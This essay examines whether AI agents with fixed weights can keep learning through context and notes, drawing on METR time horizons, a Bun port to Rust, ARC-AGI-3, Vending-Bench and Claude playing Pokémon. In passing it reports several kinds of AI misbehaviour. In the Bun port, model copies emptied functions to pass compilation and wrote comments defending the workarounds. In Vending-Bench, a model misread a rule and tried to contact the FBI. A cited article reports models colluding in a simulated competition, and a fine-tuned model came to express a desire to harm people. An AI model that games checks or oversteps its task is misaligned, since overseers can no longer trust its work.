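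In any case, I doubt the couplet results matter much for long-term planning. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline, while the retailer's agent needs plans that cover thousands of tokens. The agent can write those plans down. A model that outputs "check the units, then compute the average" has that plan in its context at every later step and can attend to it, much as the Qwen models attend to the first line of a couplet.

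### The text so far as the agent's state

From one step of the agent loop to the next, only the context changes. Software often stores the network's intermediate results to save time, but those results follow entirely from the weights and the text, including any plan at a newline. If cₜ is the context at step t, the next context is

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + actionₜ + resultₜ

and the agent at step 30 is whatever the fixed network does with c₃₀.

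This state leaves many of the agent's later choices undetermined. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The text so far is compatible with many characters, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. Suppose that nobody has told the retailer's agent whether order values should include tax. Two runs from the same context may treat tax differently. Once one of them has output "all figures exclude tax", its later steps can follow that decision, but a decision that is not written in the text is easily lost.

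Characters can also change over a long run. *Simulators* calls simulated agents "ephemeral" because they can disappear when the scene in the text changes. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved models away from the assistant end of that direction, and their behaviour changed accordingly.

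Even a small risk of losing the goal at each step adds up over a long task. If the risk is 0.1% per step and the agent never recovers, the chance that it still has the goal after 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Software can improve those odds by restating the goal at intervals. Support for the third premise therefore depends on measurements of how long real agents keep pursuing their goals.

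Training during deployment may not cure drift, because it can also change a model's character. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm people. Training an adapter every night on the retailer's transcripts might likewise change the model's character while teaching it the layout of the database.

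### What reinforcement learning adds

*Simulators* pointed out in 2022 that GPT generated no text of its own during training, so it was never rewarded for the consequences of what it wrote. Companies now use reinforcement learning in post-training, which does reward a model for the consequences of its output. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any pretraining. In 2017, Silver and colleagues' game programs reached superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go by playing against themselves. When a released model pursues a goal well, the ability could therefore come from pretraining or post-training.

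Marks and colleagues think much of a language model's agency comes from pretraining. In their account, a pretrained model can simulate a wide range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that training tends to reuse what a network already has, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. They support this with evidence that many internal features represent the same concepts before and after post-training.

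The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire new abilities when trained on difficult chess puzzles.

An experiment with coin flips also shows that post-training affects text outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised one task for heads and another for tails, then had the model continue the user's text with the result. In one message, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a water supply. The model gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, it favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while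 the pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50% of the time. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an AI assistant's agency belongs to the Assistant character, and they expect that much more post-training could create another kind of agency.

Hanna and Ameisen offer a hypothesis, which they did not test, for why reinforcement learning might improve planning in particular. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake and can miss the reward as a result.

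It is therefore unproven that goal-directed behaviour needs no learning after pretraining, and for the agents that companies sell, this may well be false. That is a problem for the view that pretraining alone is enough, but not for the view that deployed agents can do without weight updates, because the developer finishes this reinforcement learning before release. The retailer's agent runs on the release weights, which already contain whatever post-training taught it and can stay fixed from Monday to Friday. The case for a fixed-weight agent would be weakened only if those weights needed to change further in response to the retailer's own data.

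A critic can reply that if developers needed reinforcement learning to make good agents, an agent may need more of it after deployment to do an unfamiliar job. How much more depends on what the agent can carry over from earlier training. By practising on a thousand other databases before release, it can learn to check implausible figures. If a particular retailer stores prices in cents, the agent can read that in a note. The difficult cases are skills that are specific to one workplace and hard to write down, which a general ability to pursue goals does not guarantee.

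## How memory retrieval can stand in for learning

An agent with fixed weights can learn how a particular workplace operates only from the text in its context, but it can do more with that text than look things up. Given a few examples of a new rule, the network can infer the rule, and in the simplest cases it does so with the same arithmetic as training.

### Learning inside the context

Suppose that a context lists two purchases of fabric, one metre for $2 and two metres for $4, and asks what three metres cost. A programmer could train a model with a single adjustable number on this, price = w × length. Gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, changes w in small steps that reduce the error. If w starts at zero and η sets the size of the step, the first step gives

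w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the length in example i and yᵢ is its price. With η = 0.1, w₁ is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the model predicts $3 for three metres. The second step raises the prediction to $4.50 and the third to $5.25, and further steps bring it closer and closer to $6.

Language models draw on earlier parts of their context through an operation called attention. In a simplified form, attention compares the new item with each earlier one by multiplying their numbers, then adds up the contents of the earlier items in proportion to the results. If the comparison uses lengths and the contents are prices, the output for a new length x = 3 is

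η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) = 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

This is w₁x with the brackets moved. The attention layer outputs what the small model would predict after one step of training, although no weight has changed.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the general construction and shows that training can find it. The researchers trained a single layer of this simplified kind on many small problems, each with ten examples of a new random rule. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the weights they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one such step on these problems. A network with several layers can take several steps,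 and von Oswald and colleagues found that it learns to take better steps than plain gradient descent.

Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a new task from the examples it is given or recognises a task from its training. Here the network could not have memorised the rule, because the software had only just generated it at random, so the network must have worked it out from the examples. But it had been trained on a great many rules of the same form, and the result does not show whether it could work out rules of a different form.

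This small network also differs greatly from a language model. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Standard models use a more complicated attention formula, and they may also copy by finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and repeating what followed it. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) lists later constructions that carry out more elaborate statistical methods, but expresses doubt that plain attention suits general tasks. None of these results covers a model that reads the instruction "divide by 100" and follows it.

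However the model works out the price per metre, it loses that information when the session ends. In the next session, it needs the examples again or a good statement of the rule. Memory systems differ mainly in what they keep for this purpose.

### What to keep from an attempt

Raw replay keeps everything, while other designs are more selective. Reflexion, Voyager and MemGPT date from 2023 and are no longer current, but later systems still use their ideas. ACE (agentic context engineering) appeared in October 2025. The right-hand column shows what each design might keep from Monday at the retailer, when the agent found that the orders table stores prices in cents.

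| Design | What it stores | Monday's lesson in that form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw replay | Whole transcripts | Every query and result, including the suspicious 5,320 and the shop's web page |
| Reflexion | Written self-criticism after an attempt | "I nearly reported a total without checking the unit. Look up one known price first." |
| Voyager | Programs that have worked | A tested function that returns order values in dollars |
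| MemGPT | A little text in the context and a large archive outside it | "Prices are in cents" in the context, the transcript in the archive |
| ACE | A playbook of strategies, edited as experience comes in | An entry about units, amended when another table turns out to use dollars |

The extra detail in a transcript can matter much later. If it turns out in May that the web page belonged to a different shop, the transcript shows that Monday's conclusion was unreliable, but the one-line note does not. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off that condensed lessons take fewer resources to use and apply to more tasks, but a mistake in one therefore harms more tasks.

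Voyager, which played Minecraft, had an unusually good safeguard because it added a program to its library only after checking that the program worked. The retailer's agent could test a currency conversion the same way, but it can't run such a test on a note like "the finance manager prefers short answers". Reflexion depends on finding out how an attempt went. If the agent had reported $5,320 and nobody had complained, it would have had no reason to criticise itself.

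MemGPT manages a language model's context much as an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The model calls tools to move text in or out of its context, and a programmer fixes the tools and limits in advance.

### A computer made of prompts

In principle, a fixed model with an outside memory can run any program, given enough time and storage. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, becomes a universal computer of this kind when software connects it to a memory it can read and write.

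The usual way to prove this is to make the system imitate a machine already known to be universal. Schuurmans chose one with an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of rules for 15 states. In state A, for example, if the head reads 0, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. If the head reads 1, the machine writes 1, moves right and stays in A.

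Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state, beginning with worked examples of if-then statements. The software fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the text to the model. The model outputs a short line with the new symbol, the move and the next state, which the software stores before repeating the process. With 15 states and two symbols, the model can receive at most 30 different prompts, few enough to check them all. If the model handles each one correctly, it will get every step of every computation right, however long the computation runs. The software only matches and copies text and adds to a counter, so it is not the source of the universality. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later reached the same conclusion without a separate memory, by letting the model's output continue without limit.

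This bears on the claim that weight updates are necessary in principle. Gradient descent is a program, so a fixed model with a large enough store could carry it out step by step on a second network whose weights are numbers in the store. (One might reply that this is a weight update under another name.)

However, the proof does not show what a model will learn, because Schuurmans wrote the program and the model only followed it. The retailer's agent would have to write its own program, in the form of useful notes, from what it had seen. Universality does not make that more likely. Ordinary laptop processors are universal too, but they will not work out on their own that the retailer's prices are in cents.

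### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay, argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation can do most of what people want from weight updates. After each task, the model writes short notes that stay in its context permanently, and longer documentation that it can open when it needs to. The essay imagines a window of 1 million tokens, of which the current task uses 500,000. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the remaining space lasts for

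(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then, the essay supposes, the developer will have released a new version of the model, which inherits the notes and compresses them.

The essay says its numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the agent writes only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space lasts 500 days. If it does 100 tasks a day and writes the original amount of notes per task, the space lasts five days. If tasks use 900,000 tokens, there is room for ten days of notes. Doubling the window to 2 million tokens makes room for 150 days.

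Compression may also keep the notes within the window for less time than it seems to. If each new version halves the notes it inherits, they shrink on day 50 from 500,000 tokens to 250,000, and the freed space fills up in only 25 days. With a release every 50 days, the window also has to grow, as the essay expects it to. A window of 1.5 million tokens would then be enough indefinitely, because the notes would approach but never exceed 1 million tokens before each release. But each release would halve the oldest notes again, so after four releases, 1,000 tokens from the first week would be down to about 60.

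The notes don't have to stay in the context if the software can search for them in an outside store. If it inserts the ten best matches, at 1,000 tokens each, they take up 10,000 tokens whether the store holds 500 notes or 5 million. This removes the 50-day limit, but the model can still use only a small part of the past at once.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) found that retrieval helped on one task and hurt on another. It tested many memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model with a context window of 128,000 tokens. One test asked which event came next in novels that averaged 534,000 tokens. The model chose correctly 59.0% of the time with only the most recent text in its context, and 74.6% of the time with a keyword search over the whole book. In a test of summarising novels, the model scored 28.9 without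 search, and every memory system built on it scored 19.0 or less. Finding a lesson spread thinly over 300 transcripts is more like summarising a novel than identifying one event. A person or the model must distil the lesson into a note before a search can find it.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

Memory search ranks records by how closely they resemble the question, and a close match can be useless. Reddy (2026) deliberately created this problem in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An agent based on GPT-5 mini did 100 household tasks in a text simulation and stored a record of each attempt. In one run, Reddy followed every real record with three fake records of failed attempts at the same task. The software retrieved five records at a time, and the share that described a success at a relevant task fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. Their average similarity to the current task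 was still 0.87 out of 1, because a failed attempt at a task looks much like a successful one. Still, a capable model seems able to work around many useless records. The agent completed 95 tasks, compared with 88 without any memory, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Stale notes are a harder problem. After the retailer's agent notes the switch to dollars in March, its store contains two notes about the same column, and both match a question about prices. Hu, Wang and McAuley tested this problem with numbered lists of facts, up to 262,000 tokens long, in which later entries contradicted earlier ones. They told the systems that higher-numbered facts were newer and took priority. On questions about a single fact, GPT-5 mini scored 78% with the whole list in its context, and the best retrieval system, built on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, scored 54%. On questions that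 combined facts, such as where someone's spouse had died, no model or retrieval system scored above 28%.

The models could follow the instruction when the list was short. On the combined questions, o4-mini scored 80% with a list of 6,000 tokens but only 14% with 32,000. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Replacing the old note is not always enough, because the agent may also have a script that divides by 100, which would now be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a correction should reach everything derived from the original record, but that existing memory stores often keep a claim without linking it to the episodes it came from.

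Agents can also draw lessons that are too general. From one table in cents, the retailer's agent might conclude that the company stores all amounts in cents, and then understate every shipping cost by a factor of 100. Li and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that suggest opposite remedies. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, repeated rewriting made notes more useful at first and then less so, while the original records remained competitive. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, raw transcripts could make an agent worse at later tasks, while abstract lessons did not. Li and colleagues recommend keeping each lesson linked to the attempts that support it, so that the agent can check the lesson against them.

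Even an accurate note can do harm when it is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports one user's impression that the model Kimi K2.5 tends to treat any note at the start of its context as important and bring it up where it doesn't belong. Li and colleagues had a memory system called Mem0 take notes on a series of dialogues, and at intervals they tested a model on the same 50 questions with and without the notes. After 64 dialogues, the notes raised the model's score by 7.1 percentage points. After 128 they lowered it by 10.4 points, and after 256 by 13.9. The store was less than half full at the end. Regularly merging notes cut the store's size by about half, but the notes still lowered the final score.

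The cause of this decline is unclear, and a different memory system or a larger model might avoid it. Still, the model's experience ended up making it worse even though its weights never changed, which weakens the argument that notes are preferable because training makes networks forget.

Reddy found that pruning can keep a store small with very little loss of performance. Without the fake records, an agent limited to 50 records completed an average of 97.5 tasks out of 100, the same as one that kept everything. Even the agent with no memory completed 86, so there was little room for the agents to differ. The choice of what to delete mattered more once the fakes were added. Deleting the oldest records first left only 3.8% of retrieved records relevant, compared with 16.6% for a rule that scored records on features such as success, age and redundancy. However, Reddy acknowledges that the fakes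 tested the same features that this rule used. Any rule that favours recent use also risks deleting rare but important notes, such as the retailer's agent's note on the annual accounts, which it may not need for eleven months.

### Training a model to keep notes

Developers can address some of these failures before release. To write a good note, a model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and how that copy will react to the wording. *Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes the poor results so far to models that were not yet good at this, and proposes training them with reinforcement learning. The model finishes a task and writes its notes. Fresh copies then attempt more tasks with those notes in their contexts, and the reward is their combined score minus a penalty for the length of the notes. The essay suggests, as a rough guess, that 89% of the follow-up tasks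 be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore a note.

The essay offers this only as an untested sketch, but other researchers have built similar systems. Li and colleagues describe several, including Memory-R1 and AgeMem, in which reinforcement learning trains a model to decide what to write, retrieve and delete. In many such systems the developer freezes the trained model before deployment, so its skill at managing the memory stays fixed even as the contents change. The retailer's agent would be no better at taking notes on its hundredth day than on its first. *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts a similar limit. In its scheme, notes give the model the information it needs for a particular job, and any increase in the model's general intelligence must wait for the next release.

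## Long and unfamiliar tasks done with fixed weights

So far, new model releases have brought large increases in what agents can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks these increases in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the length of task each model can complete. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. Each model's weights stay fixed throughout the test, so the results show how far an agent can get within one task without changing its weights.

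### METR's time horizon

METR's test has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success at a task of length t. In simplified form,

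P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the model would have a 50% chance at a 12-hour task, 75% at a 4-hour task and 92% at a 1-hour task.

The curve doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

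GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Between those releases, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

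In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original set had no tasks longer than that. By mid-August METR had added no newer model.

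These figures are evidence against the view that a fixed-weight agent soon loses track of its goal, because an agent that forgot what it was doing every few hundred steps would probably fail most tasks that take a person 12 hours. However, the 12-hour horizon measures how long the tasks take a person. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

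The horizon also doesn't measure how much an agent improves with practice. The rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours came from new weights that developers had trained before release. No agent got better at METR's tasks by doing them, because every attempt starts with no record of the others.

### The port of Bun

In a much longer project in May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

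Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But outsiders can check that the translated program exists and runs. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number higher than any official release. He took this as good evidence that the tool was already using the Rust version.

The job used about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some copies of the model wrote code and others reviewed it. Up to 64 copies worked at once and shared the information they needed as text. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, which Claude turned into a written guide. A second file listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the copies followed both documents to translate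 all 1,448 files. Nothing worked at first, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the software wrote to files and divided among the 64 copies.

The copies also received corrections as text. Early on, the copies kept undoing each other's work with commands that affected shared files, so Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, some copies "fixed" functions that would not compile by emptying them, and wrote long comments to defend such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Within a few hours, that one rule had stopped the problem across dozens of copies without any training.

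But a person had noticed the problem. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and prompted Claude to change the loops when something went wrong. So the port is good evidence that notes can coordinate a very large job, but weaker evidence that fixed-weight agents can identify their own recurring mistakes.

The job also suited them unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and an existing set of tests made more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run of those tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner's team later fixed 19 known bugs that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside one kind of check, while Rust leaves that code out of the released program.

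### Games without instructions

A model that translates Zig into Rust was almost certainly trained on a great deal of both languages, so ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of unfamiliar work. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, and the agent has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning before it can plan. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. To score well, an agent must solve the games in few actions compared with people.

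ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It reached 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses row by row:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
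| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize describes no training with either harness, so θ is the same in both columns. The harnesses differ in c, what the model receives at each step. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses the earlier part of the conversation when the conversation gets too long.

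OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra fit it.

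It is less clear which of the two changes matters more for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning set to "none", Astra on the Provider Adapter still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement may come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

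This is strong evidence that an agent can fail for lack of memory and recover without any change to its weights. The weights still matter a great deal. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored above 96%, although on different sets of games. One software company claims a much larger effect for a third model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 on the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

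Astra's notes suggest it had worked out how the games behave. In one game, it developed a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote planned sequences of changes as lines like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It used another script to compare its predictions with what happened. It wasn't succeeding by trying everything, since on the Provider Adapter at the "max" setting it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

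That is at least a small case of continual learning under the strict definition, because the model discovered unfamiliar rules by itself and built on them. However, it only had to remember them until the game ended. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are tightly bounded and deterministic, with fixed goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### A year with a vending machine

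Agents have done much worse at running a small simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. It received the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step and could save anything else in three kinds of note store. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

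Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, while a person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, and on average every model stopped selling before its run was over.

In its shortest run, Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and told its assistant to stock the machine with goods that weren't there. The business would fail if it could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, but Sonnet misread this as ten days without a sale. It announced that it was closing the business, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to contact the FBI.

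Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between such breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, and they suggest that memory limits were not the cause. Their test supports only the narrower conclusion that agents did not typically collapse as soon as old messages began to drop out. An agent can still do badly later because it never saved a fact or never looked it up. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business in its notes but never read any of the summaries. More storage would not have fixed that, and weight updates probably would not have corrected a misread rule in time.

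Results have improved since then. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026 Futurism reported average final balances of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a later version where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the competitors affect each other's prices.

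These balances are still low. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an estimate by Andon Labs, the company that built the test, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Opus 4.6 made roughly an eighth of that. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than measuring it by having a person run the machine for a year.

### Pokémon Red with notes

David Hershey of Anthropic told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he set up a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red, a 1990s children's video game, to see how the model copes with work over a very long period. The model receives screenshots, chooses which buttons to press and keeps notes in files. In an early run it took perhaps 140 hours to win three of the eight badges, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, while the average person finishes the whole game in 26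 hours.

By December 2025 the notes had become a strength. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an essay based on a regular viewer's observations, reports that the model could repeat a task once it had done it and written down how. But a single false assumption in a note could delay it for days. The essay makes the usual comparison with amnesia and expects the limitation to last until developers find a better form of memory or continual learning. It also describes the model as obsessed with short-term goals and uninterested in doing two things at once.

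*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recounts that Opus 4.5 spent weeks and more than 50,000 steps in an office building where the player has to find a key card. The card was lying on the floor, and the model treated items on the floor as worthless. In a later building, it kept writing its mistakes into its notes and needed 112,000 steps. It also recovered from some errors. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that it missed an item needed much later in the game, identified the omission after several more stages and went back for it.

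The next version, Opus 4.6, was much faster but spent months in a cave near the end of the game, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. It had great trouble recognising the switches. One viewer recalls that it once wrote a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. By then Hershey had given the model tools to zoom in and save screenshots, but *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* credits the success mainly to better vision, which let Opus 4.7 see the switches.

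The switches are the best example here of experience that is hard to carry forward in words. A child who has seen two or three of them will recognise the next one, but Opus 4.6 had to compare a written description with each new screen. New weights eventually solved the problem, which fits the case for weight updates, but Anthropic had trained those weights before release, and they came with a general improvement in vision. A saved picture might also have helped, since Opus 4.7 once identified a building by comparing it with a screenshot it had kept.

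Pokémon is a poor test of learning in one respect, because models' training data includes guides to it. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze repeated a demonstration in which Claude Fable 5 played a remake of the game from screenshots alone. The model wrote down the name of an item, "Oak's Parcel", 141 turns before the game first showed it. Claude's good progress may therefore come from recalling its training text, and the long delays show what happens when that text doesn't help.

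### Tasks that reward little learning on the job

A defender of weight updates can accept the successes above but argue that the tasks required little that an agent could learn only by doing the job. METR largely agrees about its own tasks, which it designs to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. The professionals whose completion times determine a task's length have hardly any background on it, and METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 8 hours of an experienced employee's work.

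At the retailer, an analyst with three years in the job might take five minutes to answer a question that would take a new analyst two hours, mostly spent learning how the database works. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon would probably answer it too. METR's method would give that agent the same score whether it remembered that the database stores amounts in cents or had to rediscover this each time.

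Real work is also messier than test tasks. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Many jobs depend on other people and have no clear test of success, so even a much longer time horizon would not measure how much months of experience in one job help.

The objection applies to some results more than others. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes new faults, and an agent has to remember what it has already tried. ARC-AGI-3 depends almost entirely on learning, though only for the length of a game. The vending machine test is closer to a job, since an agent that notices which products sell at weekends can use this for the rest of the year. In its best run, Sonnet did notice that sales rose at weekends. But the reported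 balances don't compare agents with and without their notes, and poor judgement could lose as much money as poor memory. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, notes that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. It treats as a separate group the tests that measure whether agents turn past experience into reusable abilities.

Anthropic reports one comparison of this kind in its announcement of Claude Fable 5. It had models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without persistent notes files, and the notes improved performance three times as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, an earlier model. This suggests that a better model gets more out of its notes while its weights stay fixed. But the figure is the company's own, and Fable 5's improvement may still have been small.

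## The argument from learning on the job

A notes file can help a model play a card game but may hold far less than a video editor learns in six months. Dwarkesh Patel, who employs video editors, starts his case for continual learning from what people like them can do that models can't. In a June 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes spending over a hundred hours on tools that use language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and draft essays passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten and still hires people for such work.

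In that essay and a sequel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel makes four claims and draws a conclusion from them:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they improve with practice. Over months they absorb how a workplace operates, examine their own failures and make many small corrections.
2. A language model starts each session without what it picked up in the last one.
3. Written notes cannot pass on that kind of skill.
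4. Developers cannot train the skills in beforehand, because they differ between firms, between people and even from one day to the next.
5. So fixed-weight models can do many separate tasks but cannot replace employees in most long-term work.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, by contrast, had told him that companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years even without further progress, because data on those tasks is easy to collect.

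### What a written note leaves out

Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph to show the model what he wanted, its suggestions for the next paragraph can be good. The software discards that context when the session ends, and he thinks a summary would preserve too little of it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by having a student try once, make a mistake and leave, then giving written notes on the mistake to the next beginner. He argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

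The comparison is fair when the reader of the notes lacks the ability entirely. But a model is already very skilled at editing text, so it is often more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band, reads that this band plays the bridge twice, and can use the note at once. Patel's tasks probably involve both kinds of lesson. "Cut the small talk at the start" can be written in a note, but a sense of which remark will amuse his audience may be hard to write down.

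Patel's example from programming is weaker. Claude Code condenses long sessions into summaries, and he finds that afterwards it often reverses an improvement he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary omits the reason for it. One more sentence in the summary, giving that reason, might have prevented the reversal.

The December sequel has a better example. A biologist told Patel that she had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and that a job contains many such small tasks, so building a training pipeline for each would not be worthwhile. A written description may not help much either, as with the floor switches that Claude Opus 4.6 kept failing to recognise in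 Pokémon. But a few labelled pictures in the context might work, so the example is stronger evidence against text summaries than against memory in general.

Patel also sees a contradiction in how AI companies behave. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But a company that expects models to learn on the job soon may still train in a skill because millions of customers need it now. Patel grants that this makes sense for common tools such as browsers.

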